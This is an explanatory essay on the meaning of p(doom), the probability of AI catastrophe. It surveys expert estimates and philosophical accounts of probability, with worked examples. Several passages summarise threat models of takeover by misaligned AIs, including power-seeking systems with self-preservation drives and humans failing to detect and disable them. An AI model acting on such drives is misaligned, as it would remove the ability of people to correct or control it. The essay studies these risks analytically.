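# Is There a True Probability of AI Catastrophe? What p(doom) Means When the Outcome Depends on What People Do

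## What p(doom) is and why its meaning is disputed

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover. Researchers, executives and commentators usually state it as a percentage. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks such a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. People use the number to compare opinions quickly and to argue for policies. Growiec and Prettner (2026), for example, calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify substantial investment in AI safety research.

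It is unclear whether p(doom) has a true value that estimates could match. An AI catastrophe can happen at most once, so nobody can count how often it occurs. Whether it happens also depends partly on choices that companies, governments and voters have not yet made, and some of them will make those choices after reading estimates of p(doom).

### Where the term came from

*La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in L'Express, follows a 2023 New York Times article in tracing the first use of the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer, Tim Tyler, used it in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler was a sceptic writing about doom in general (one of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5). He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested it was because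 frightening predictions attract attention. In 2010 he argued that the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, was a poor source for an estimate of p(doom) because it asked for donations to save the world.

Tyler assumed that p(doom) had a correct value. An estimate can be too high only if it exceeds such a value, and in the 2010 discussion he distinguished "the actual value of p(DOOM)" from people's social reasons for predicting the end of the world. Most later users of the term have also talked as if it had an actual value, usually without saying what that value would measure.

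The term stayed within a small circle for more than a decade. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly of AI's dangers. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that by September 2026 an "esoteric debate" had become a question for lawmakers, investors and the general public.

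### How far apart the numbers are

The p(doom) values that people stated or repeated in 2025 and 2026 cover nearly the whole scale. In September 2026, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. In April 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said 70 to 80%. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go very badly. In September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). At the low end, the Axios article reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess a wild one but considers doom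 much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Surveys show a similar spread among less famous people. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers on extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and another quarter gave between 25% and 100%. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on such risks, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The higher median is unsurprising, since that question did not single out AI and most people at such a meeting had already decided that the risks deserve their careers. The wide range is more informative because it appears even in a group with so much in common.

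Estimates of p(doom) differ partly because experts disagree about the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with nine statements, and found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, because future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off if they misbehave. Others saw it as an agent that people may fail to control, because advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and power. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the sizes of the clusters are weak evidence of how common each view is among experts. But people who disagree this much about what AI will be like would disagree about the risk even if the question were worded carefully.

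### Which event, and by when

Careless wording also accounts for some of the spread in estimates. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, Isaac King criticises the term because some speakers count dystopian futures as doom while others count only extinction, some count only disasters by a certain date such as 2040, and some leave out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI system that works as intended. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Barnard imagines two people with the same p(doom). One expects AI to strip humans for their atoms. The other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live well, but humanity misses nearly all the value the future could have held. Preventing these two outcomes would plausibly take quite different measures.

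A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on which event counts as doom. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. For the probability that a takeover would lead to extinction, he largely relied on his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AIs, meaning systems that go egregiously against their developer's intentions. Greenblatt puts the probability of extinction at around 25% if a takeover happens. Multiplying the two estimates gives a probability of about 9% for extinction resulting from a takeover in the coming decade. Someone who accepted both estimates could truthfully report a p(doom) of 35% if doom meant takeover, or 9% if it meant extinction.

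The period an estimate covers is also easy to misstate. In the body of the Los Angeles Times article, Hubinger's estimate is for "the next decade", which runs to about 2036. The summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which leaves about four years. Growiec and Prettner say p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the twenty-first century. They distinguish it from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Someone who doubts that such AI will come soon may give a low figure for the century and a high one for p(doom|TAI).

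From here on, catastrophe, or D, means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI before 2100, except where a source defines it differently. The date is a convention, and none of the later arguments depend on it. Because the definition includes loss of control, it avoids the dispute over how many people would survive a takeover. According to AISafety.info, p(doom) is the probability that the catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is inevitable, although the word "doom" suggests inevitability. D therefore includes a catastrophe that people could easily have prevented but did not.

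### What remains unclear once the event is fixed

Two people can agree on D and on the technology and still give different numbers, because they make different assumptions about what people will do. In September 2026 the developer behind the speech-synthesis site 15.ai put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, partly on the grounds that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Someone with the same opinion of the technology who assumed that nobody would intervene could reach a much higher figure. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gave 50% on the assumption that someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His figure doesn't account for the possibility that people choose not to build it.

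A related difficulty arises when people talk about reducing the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers only extinction by AI. He remarks that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1% (a tenth of a percentage point, judging by his arithmetic), the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. This makes sense if the probability is a feature of the world that research can lower, or if the comparison is between a future in which mathematicians join the effort and one in which they don't. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that p(doom) is only an opinion, because people can also lower their estimates after hearing reassuring news, and that change of mind doesn't save lives by itself.

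Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" and is only reporting a "gut feeling". The two remarks, which Axios prints side by side, suggest different things. Even a wild guess is about something and can be wrong about it, whereas a person who honestly reports a gut feeling has made no mistake, whatever the world is like.

If the outcome depends on later choices, a p(doom) of 20%, given without explanation, could mean any of three things. It might be a forecast that includes those choices and the uncertainty about what people will do. It might be an estimate of some fact about the world as it stands today. Or it might be the risk under an assumed course of action, such as carrying on as now, that the speaker has not spelled out.

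### Four terms and a small model

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures how likely something is. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of A given B is written P(A | B) and equals P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0. For example, a fair die shows an even number with probability 1/2. Given that it shows more than three, the probability is 2/3, because two of the three remaining faces (four, five and six) are even.

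Credence is a person's degree of belief, again between 0 and 1. If a friend has tossed a coin and is hiding it under her hand, a sensible credence in heads is 0.5, although the coin has already landed. Chance is a probability that belongs to the world itself, whatever anyone believes. The standard example is a radioactive atom, which on the usual reading of the physics has a 0.5 chance of decaying within one half-life. Philosophers disagree about how far chance in this sense extends beyond such cases.

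A simple model can help distinguish the possible meanings of p(doom). All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, each with probability 0.5. Suppose also that there is only one possible safety policy, such as a mandatory test before anyone may run a very powerful system, and that society either adopts it or does not.

| Danger | Probability of this level of danger | Safety policy | Probability of this choice, given the danger | Probability of catastrophe (D) in this case |
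|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | Adopted | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.5 | Not adopted | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.5 | Adopted | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Low | 0.5 | Not adopted | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.50 to 0.20 when the danger is high, and from 0.04 to 0.02 when it is low. People are much more likely to adopt it when the danger is high, because they see warning signs and react to them. The model therefore includes their choice, which is some evidence of how dangerous the situation is.

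Several numbers in this model could be called p(doom). An onlooker who knows only the table would average over both levels of danger and both choices. Another who has just read that the policy passed would look only at the cases in which it did. A legislator deciding whether to impose the policy wants the probability of catastrophe if it were in force whether or not the warning signs had appeared. An engineer who has found that the danger is high would ignore the low-danger cases. All four use the table correctly but get different figures.

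Which of these figures, if any, deserves to be called the true p(doom) depends on what such a number is, and there are four main views:

- A p(doom) is a credence, a report of how strongly a particular person, with the evidence that person has, believes that the catastrophe will happen.
- The catastrophe has a real chance now, which the state of the world settles, and a stated p(doom) is a better or worse estimate of it.
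- Only the risk under a stated policy is well defined, so a p(doom) that names no policy is incomplete.
- The evidence is too weak to justify any single number, and the most anyone should offer is a range.

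## The view that p(doom) is a degree of belief

The simplest account of p(doom) treats it as a credence, or degree of belief. Subjectivists understand all probability this way. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the theory in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Betting rates and coherence

Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something to degree 0.20 or 0.25, so Ramsey and de Finetti measured degrees of belief by people's choices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI law passes this year and nothing otherwise. Someone who would buy the ticket for anything less than $60, and sell it for anything more, considers $60 a fair price. Her credence that the law will pass is that price divided by the $100 prize, or 0.6.

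Ramsey and de Finetti both looked for beliefs in betting, since they thought that ordinary life is full of bets. De Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933) starts from the observation that everyone makes conjectures and acts on how probable they seem. Ramsey gave the example of going to the station, which is a bet that the train will run.

Betting rates also explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the law will pass and 0.6 that it won't. She considers $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 on either result. If she buys both tickets, she pays $120 and collects $100, so she loses $20 whether or not the law passes. If both credences were 0.4, she would sell the two tickets for $80 and have to pay out $100. She avoids a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 1. Similar arguments cover the other rules, including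 the one for conditional probability, which uses bets that are cancelled if the condition isn't met.

Subjectivists call credences incoherent if they permit a sure loss of this kind. Two tickets that together always pay $100 are worth $100, so someone who values them at $120 has made a mistake even if no bookmaker ever exploits it.

Ramsey knew that bets are a crude measure of belief. An extra $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and the offer of a bet can change what someone thinks. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of credence. He treated the rules of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Any choice can then be evidence of a credence, including which career or pension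 someone picks.

### Why a single event is no obstacle

This definition doesn't require an event to happen more than once. The law will either pass this year or not, and someone who is unsure can still name a fair price for a ticket on it. Frequencies still matter as evidence, although they aren't what a credence measures. Someone who learns that most bills of this type fail will probably lower her price.

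The event doesn't have to be in the future. Wagenmakers, in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, annotates the preface to the 1974 edition of *Theory of Probability*, where de Finetti writes that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something". We may be uncertain about a past we have forgotten or a calculation nobody has bothered to do. De Finetti's example is the digits of π. Someone who hasn't looked up the 2,001st digit can have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, even though the digit could never have been different. For the same reason, he thought the dispute over determinism had no bearing on probability. Even if the laws of physics already settle whether AI will destroy humanity, people who can't work out the answer may still reasonably assign that outcome a probability of 20%.

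### How future choices enter the number

A credence in D has to account for what people will do. We can do this with the law of total probability. We list cases of which exactly one must occur, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of D in that case, and add the results. The worked example has four cases.

| Danger | Safety policy | Probability of this case | Probability of D in this case | Product |
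|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Adopted | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| High | Not adopted | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Low | Adopted | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Low | Not adopted | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.164, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 16.4%. Anyone who accepts the table and knows nothing else must have this credence to be coherent. The figure takes into account that the policy may or may not happen.

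The result depends heavily on how someone expects society to respond. Suppose she thinks that, if the danger were high, society would adopt the policy with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. Her overall figure is then 13.4%. Someone with less faith in governments, who puts that probability at 0.2, gets 23.9%.

One objection is that people can't have a probability for something they influence. In a 2026 exchange about p(doom), a critic asked readers for the probability that they would say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, and suggested they ask instead what they wanted to say. A defender of p(doom) replied that the probability was close to zero, because the defender was alone and typing, had no reason to speak and didn't plan to. That estimate already took account of the defender's power to say the word. The defender added that for almost anyone, the difference between their best and worst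 future choices probably changes p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points.

That last remark is plausible for a private citizen and much less so for a president or the head of an AI company. The "Zimbabwe" reply also concerns someone who has effectively made up her mind, and some philosophers deny that a person who is still deciding can have a credence about her own choice. An onlooker, though, can have credences about other people's decisions just as she can about the weather.

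### What people learn by asking

If p(doom) is a degree of belief, asking people for theirs is a way to learn about them. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, defends the question on roughly these grounds. By his count, more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside the range of 10% to 90% or dispute the idea of giving one. He concedes that if everyone agreed the answer lay within that range, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. He thinks a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer when Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, because most of their disagreement about policy followed from those numbers.

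*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a short essay, makes a similar case. It recommends opening with the question and following up with "why do you believe that?" Its author's p(doom) is about 80%, and most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The 80% therefore already includes a forecast about policy, so it is not the author's estimate of the risk if governments do nothing.

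Neither defence needs p(doom) to have a true value. It is enough that people answer honestly and that those who give very different answers tend to disagree about something worth discussing.

### Estimates with human responses inside

Some estimates are published with their reasoning, which explicitly includes human choices. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research needed to make it that powerful. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

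The paper compares the four safeguards to biased coins, tossed one after another until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The paper estimates how likely each safeguard is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the four probabilities. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when needed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The paper's strong optimist gives each safeguard a 90% chance, which makes the probability 0.01%, and its pessimist gives each a 10% chance, which makes it about 66%.

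The paper also considers someone who puts the chance of success at 10% for scientific barriers, 20% for a ban, 50% for safe goals and 40% for detection. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. It would be 27% if she thought a ban was impossible and 13.5% if she gave it a 50% chance. Her estimate for the ban depends on how she expects people to react to events. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents could lead governments to act, and that large accidents would be more likely to do so but are less likely to happen.

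These figures are not directly comparable with other estimates of D. The paper covers the next few thousand years, and it counts near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice as doom, but not the mere loss of political control. It also contains an arithmetic slip. For someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, the paper lists a probability of doom between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

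The multiplication shows which credences fit together. Someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will hold AI back can keep her p(doom) below 5% only if she gives humanity a more than 75% chance of surviving if they fail. Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that low estimates need surprisingly confident assumptions. But they don't derive the inputs from data, and inputs ranging from 10% to 90% give equally coherent answers that differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

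In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied his credences in six claims, each credence conditional on the earlier claims being true. He gave 65% to the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. He gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. One later claim is that AI systems' efforts to gain power would grow until they disempowered humanity, which depends partly on how well people correct the first failures. The product was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable" and "subjective". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

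Carlsmith lists several ways such a calculation can mislead. People may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier claims proved true. They are also reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product. He gives numbers anyway, because a phrase like "significant risk" makes disagreements harder to find, and because people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no forecast.

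### How a credence should change

Coherence also requires a person's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the next generation of AI will be "scary smart". If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her p(doom) today has to be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If she says 10% now because the new systems still seem far away, she is ignoring something she already expects to learn.

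The direction of the next change can still be predictable. In Carlsmith's example, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, will be big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 8%. One mile downstream, she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and it will fall to zero. She will probably become more worried, but the probability-weighted average of her possible future credences is 80% × 10%, or 8%, the same as her current credence.

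Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but probably safe is in a similar position. Her p(doom) may well rise as it becomes clear that the technology is coming, and this isn't a sign of irrationality unless it rises too far. A coherent person can't think there is more than a 1/x chance that her credence will become x times as large. If someone at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average of her possible future credences, which should equal her current 1%.

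Carlsmith used this reasoning to criticise his own estimate of 5%. He had given a 65% probability to the arrival of the relevant systems, so an overall estimate of 5% implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival once they existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. His 5% was therefore too low given his other beliefs, and he could see this without knowing any true p(doom).

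### Two meanings of a true credence

In his 1974 preface, de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. On his view, there is a fact about whether D will happen and a fact about what a given person believes, but there is no probability in the world for her number to match. If he was right, Tim Tyler's complaint that people overestimate p(doom) can only mean that they give a higher number than Tyler would, or that they reason badly.

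Many scientists find this too permissive. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* cites Dawid and Galavotti's remark that de Finetti's slogan has encouraged people, including physicists and forensic scientists, to suspect subjectivism of being an "anything goes" approach. Someone can coherently give D a probability of 0.0001% or 99.99%, so some people object that credences of this sort can't be wrong.

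A second answer is that p(doom) is a degree of belief that can be judged against the evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson distinguishes a person's credence in a claim from the claim's evidential probability, which is how far her evidence supports it, whatever she believes. He writes evidential probability as P(h | e), where h is the claim, e is everything she knows, and P measures how plausible claims are before any investigation. On this account, a person's p(doom) can be mistaken even if it is coherent, because she can misjudge how far her evidence supports the claim.

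There would still be no single true p(doom) for everyone. An engineer who has seen a company's unpublished safety tests has different evidence from a newspaper reader, so the correct figure for her may be different. Anyone who makes a claim about the true value would have to specify whose evidence they mean, or which body of evidence, such as everything published by October 2026.

It is also unclear how anyone would find the value. The evidence in the worked example is a table that supports 16.4%, but in reality nobody is given such a table, and people disagree about entries such as the 0.5 for high danger. Williamson's definition includes the claim that P exists but no method for calculating it. Ramsey had objected to John Maynard Keynes's earlier theory of this type on the grounds that he couldn't perceive the relations of support Keynes described.

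Another difficulty is how much reasoning to include. Wagenmakers quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who held that the probability that the 10,000th digit of e is a 5 is not 0.1, because mathematics either entails that it is or rules it out, even if nobody has done the calculation. If published evidence about AI also has consequences that nobody has noticed, an ideal reasoner using that evidence could reach a probability far from any human expert's.

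### Bets on extinction

The subjectivist account originally measured a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. This method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner even if she is certain that it will, so the most she would pay for it is close to zero, whatever she believes. Including permanent loss of human control in D helps only a little, since there may be no courts to enforce the bet and nothing to buy with the winnings.

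One way around this is for the person who doesn't expect doom to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

If p is the borrower's credence in doom before the deadline, she expects to repay (1 − p) × $200. If she values a later dollar as much as a dollar now, the deal is attractive when this is less than $100, which means p is above 50%. But most people prefer money sooner. If she values a later dollar at 80 cents, the threshold falls to 37.5%.

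Such a bet shows that a belief about extinction can have financial consequences, but it measures the belief poorly. The terms resemble a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who could borrow more cheaply from a bank would have no reason to accept them, however pessimistic she was. A pessimist who takes the bet benefits from being right only if she spends the money before the deadline. People may also bet small sums more for publicity than because of a considered credence. The result can't settle who had the better number, because survival in 2030 is compatible with every credence in extinction below 100%.

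Ramsey's later account makes this less damaging. If credences are part of the best explanation of all a person's choices, she can reveal her p(doom) by changing careers or stopping her pension contributions. Those choices also depend on what she values and enjoys, so they support a rough judgement, such as "she takes this seriously", better than they support a percentage.

### Scoring forecasters on other questions

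A different test scores forecasts after the event. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone's credence is p and she reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes. This holds for a single event as well as for many.

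This scoring method fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score if it happened. Only the (1 − p)q² term remains, and the forecaster minimises it by reporting zero whatever she believes. Each year humanity survives will also make the people with the lowest figures look best, including those who had no good reason for them.

Forecasters can instead earn a reputation on questions that do get answers, partly by being well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster's p(doom) more seriously than a stranger's. Track records can also help test some of the inputs to p(doom). In the worked example, people will eventually find out whether society adopted the policy, so a record of forecasting legislation is relevant to the 0.7 and the 0.1.

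The record is much weaker evidence about the probability of D in each case. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts of an event like D, and skill at forecasting elections within a year may not carry over to forecasting a century of technology. Small probabilities are hard to check even on ordinary questions. Over a hundred questions, someone who always says 1% expects one event and someone who always says 2% expects two, so luck could easily make the less accurate forecaster look better.

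Good calibration doesn't single out one correct number either. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another, who knows more, gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which five happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, although she disagrees with the first forecaster about every event. Because she knew more, her average Brier score is better, at 0.09 against 0.25. But someone who knew even more could have given 100% to each event that happened and 0% to each that didn't, so her better score is no evidence that 90% was a fact about the world.

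## The view that catastrophe has a real chance now

Some people who state a p(doom) think that the world, as it stands today, has an actual tendency towards catastrophe. They mean their number as an estimate of that tendency, and not only as a report of their own beliefs. On this view, a person could be coherent and well informed and still give the wrong number, just as someone can make a sensible guess at a mountain's height and miss by a hundred metres. Tim Tyler's complaint that people overestimate p(doom) would then be literally true or false.

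### Popper's propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the best-known account of such a tendency in the 1950s. He had earlier understood probability as how often a result occurs in a long series of trials, but an example with two dice helped change his mind. Suppose someone makes a long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, but uses a fair die for two or three of the throws. The fair die's throws belong to a series in which a quarter of the results are sixes, yet each has a 1/6 probability of showing a six.

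Popper treated probability as a propensity, the tendency of a whole physical set-up to produce a given outcome. A set-up can have a propensity even if it operates only once.

For D, the set-up is the present state of the world, including AI companies and their methods, governments, and voters. Human choices are like any other events the set-up may produce, such as faults in a training run. A legislator's propensity to vote for a safety test contributes to the propensity for D, and so does the possibility that an alarming estimate of p(doom) will change her mind.

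The theory doesn't give us the size of the propensity, or a way to measure it in a set-up that nobody can run twice. It also fits some probabilities badly, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out. In the worked example, the probability that society had adopted the policy, given that the catastrophe happened, is 0.071 / 0.164, or about 43%. That is a reasonable credence for someone who learns of the catastrophe first and wonders about the policy. But it is hard to see how it could be a propensity, because a catastrophe has no tendency to produce an earlier vote.

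### A chance that changes with time

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the American philosopher David Lewis wrote more about how chance behaves than about what it is. He accepted the subjectivist account of credence but thought that science also needs objective chance.

In Lewis's account, an event has a chance at a particular time, and that chance can change. He imagined someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start she may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. She wanders into a bad region, and by 11:30 her chance has fallen to 26%. Then she gets lucky, and by 11:45 it has risen to 78%. She arrives at 11:49. Since "what's past is no longer chancy," as Lewis put it, her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 100% from then on.

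A real p(doom) would behave in the same way. The chance of D might be 10% today, rise to 30% if an arms race begins and fall to 5% if a treaty ends it. Once 2100 has passed it will be either 0 or 1. Someone who gave 10% in 2016 and someone who gives 25% in 2026 could therefore both be right. Survival wouldn't show that the chance had been low all along, since the walker who reached the centre really did have only a 26% chance at 11:30. (Whether anyone could later recover such a figure is a separate question.)

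Chances must also be consistent over time, as a coherent person's credences are. Lewis showed that an event's later chance equals its earlier chance conditional on everything that happened in between.

### Matching belief to chance

Lewis connected chance to belief with a rule he called the Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows that the chance of an event is x should believe to degree x that it will happen. In symbols, if A is the event, X is the proposition that its chance at a given time is x, and E is any other admissible information, then a reasonable credence C satisfies

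C(A | X and E) = x.

As a rule, information about the past is "admissible" and information about how things will turn out is not. Suppose someone is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon. She then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses and that it is unevenly weighted. This might reasonably shake her certainty about the chance. But if it doesn't, Lewis argued, her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because past tosses bear on the next one only through its chance. In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. This information is inadmissible because it is about the result itself, and she should now be nearly certain of heads.

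People seldom know a chance for certain. In another of Lewis's examples, someone has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35% and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80%, or 62%, which is not one of the three possible chances.

Lewis also restated the principle in a form that helps with the question of whose evidence should count in evidential probability. The chance of an event now is the credence that any reasonable person would have if she knew the complete history of the world up to now and exactly how chances depend on history. On this account, the true p(doom) is the credence of such a person, who knows everything about the past, including every company's unpublished test results, but has no special knowledge of the future.

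Lewis later decided that the principle had a problem and replaced it in 1994 with a more complicated one. Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, argues that we can keep the original even if we have to reject Lewis's restatement of it.

### Two chances and a reasonable belief that equals neither

In the worked example, suppose the level of danger is already a fact about how AI systems behave, although nobody has discovered it. The policy vote is still to come, and the table gives the chances. If the danger is high, the chance of D is

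0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29, or 29%.

If it is low, the chance is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

An onlooker who gives each level of danger a probability of 0.5 should have a credence in D of 0.5 × 29% + 0.5 × 3.8%, or 16.4%. Yet she can be certain that 16.4% is not the chance of D. If asked for the true p(doom), she should say that it is either 29% or 3.8% and that she doesn't know which.

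This separates the criticism that an estimate is inaccurate from the criticism that it is unreasonable, which people often confuse. If the danger is low, her 16.4% is too high as an estimate of the chance, but it is still the most reasonable credence she could have. Someone who said 3.8% on a hunch would be closer to the truth but no more rational.

The vote will change the chance of D. With high danger, the chance will fall from 29% to 20% if the policy passes and rise to 50% if it fails. Her credence will move differently because she also learns something from the result. If the policy passes, she will suspect that legislators saw warning signs. Her credence will then rise to 0.071 / 0.40, or about 18%, even though the policy reduces the chance of D at either level of danger.

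The same table could describe a world in which the chance of D today is 16.4%. In that world, how dangerous AI will be is not yet settled. It depends on which of two designs companies happen to find next year, and each has a chance of 0.5. Whether a p(doom) of 16.4% is true of the world therefore depends on which questions are already settled.

### If the present already fixes the future

Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the present state of the world and those laws already determine the vote, whether there is a catastrophe, and every reaction to this year's estimates of p(doom).

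*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) sets out a problem for this view if the world is deterministic. Suppose catastrophe now has a 20% chance of happening. By the Principal Principle, anyone who knows this should be 20% confident that it will happen, whatever else she knows about the past. But in a deterministic world, someone who also knew the complete past and the laws of nature could work out whether it will happen, so she should be either 0% or 100% confident. She can't meet both requirements, so the chance is not 20%. The same argument rules out every figure except 0 and 100%.

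Popper and Lewis both accepted this conclusion, in passages that the philosopher Barry Loewer quotes. Lewis wrote, "There is no chance without chance." If they were right and the world is deterministic, the true p(doom) is zero if humanity is going to survive and 100% if it isn't. Everyone who gave a figure between 1% and 99% was wrong about this probability, although no one has been trying to estimate it.

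Determinism would not undermine credences, as de Finetti argued, so the onlooker's 16.4% would still be reasonable. But someone who wants p(doom) to be a fact about the world, with a value other than 0 or 1, would need a different account of it.

### The share of quantum branches

Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, is the obvious place to look for real chances, since its predictions are probabilities. Physicists disagree about where those probabilities come from. Loewer explains that on some theories, a system's wave function (the mathematical description of its state) evolves deterministically but has some chance at any moment of suddenly collapsing into a narrower one. These theories include real chances of the kind Lewis wanted. On the many-worlds theory, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function never collapses, and every possible result occurs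 in its own branch of reality.

*Making Sense of P(doom)*, a 2025 post on the blog Axionic, applies the second idea to AI. It defines the objective p(doom) as the measure of the quantum timelines in which doom occurs by a stated date. According to the post, this number exists but nobody can know it. The post compares it to a person's risk of cancer, which is real and unknown, but she still has to estimate it to look after her health.

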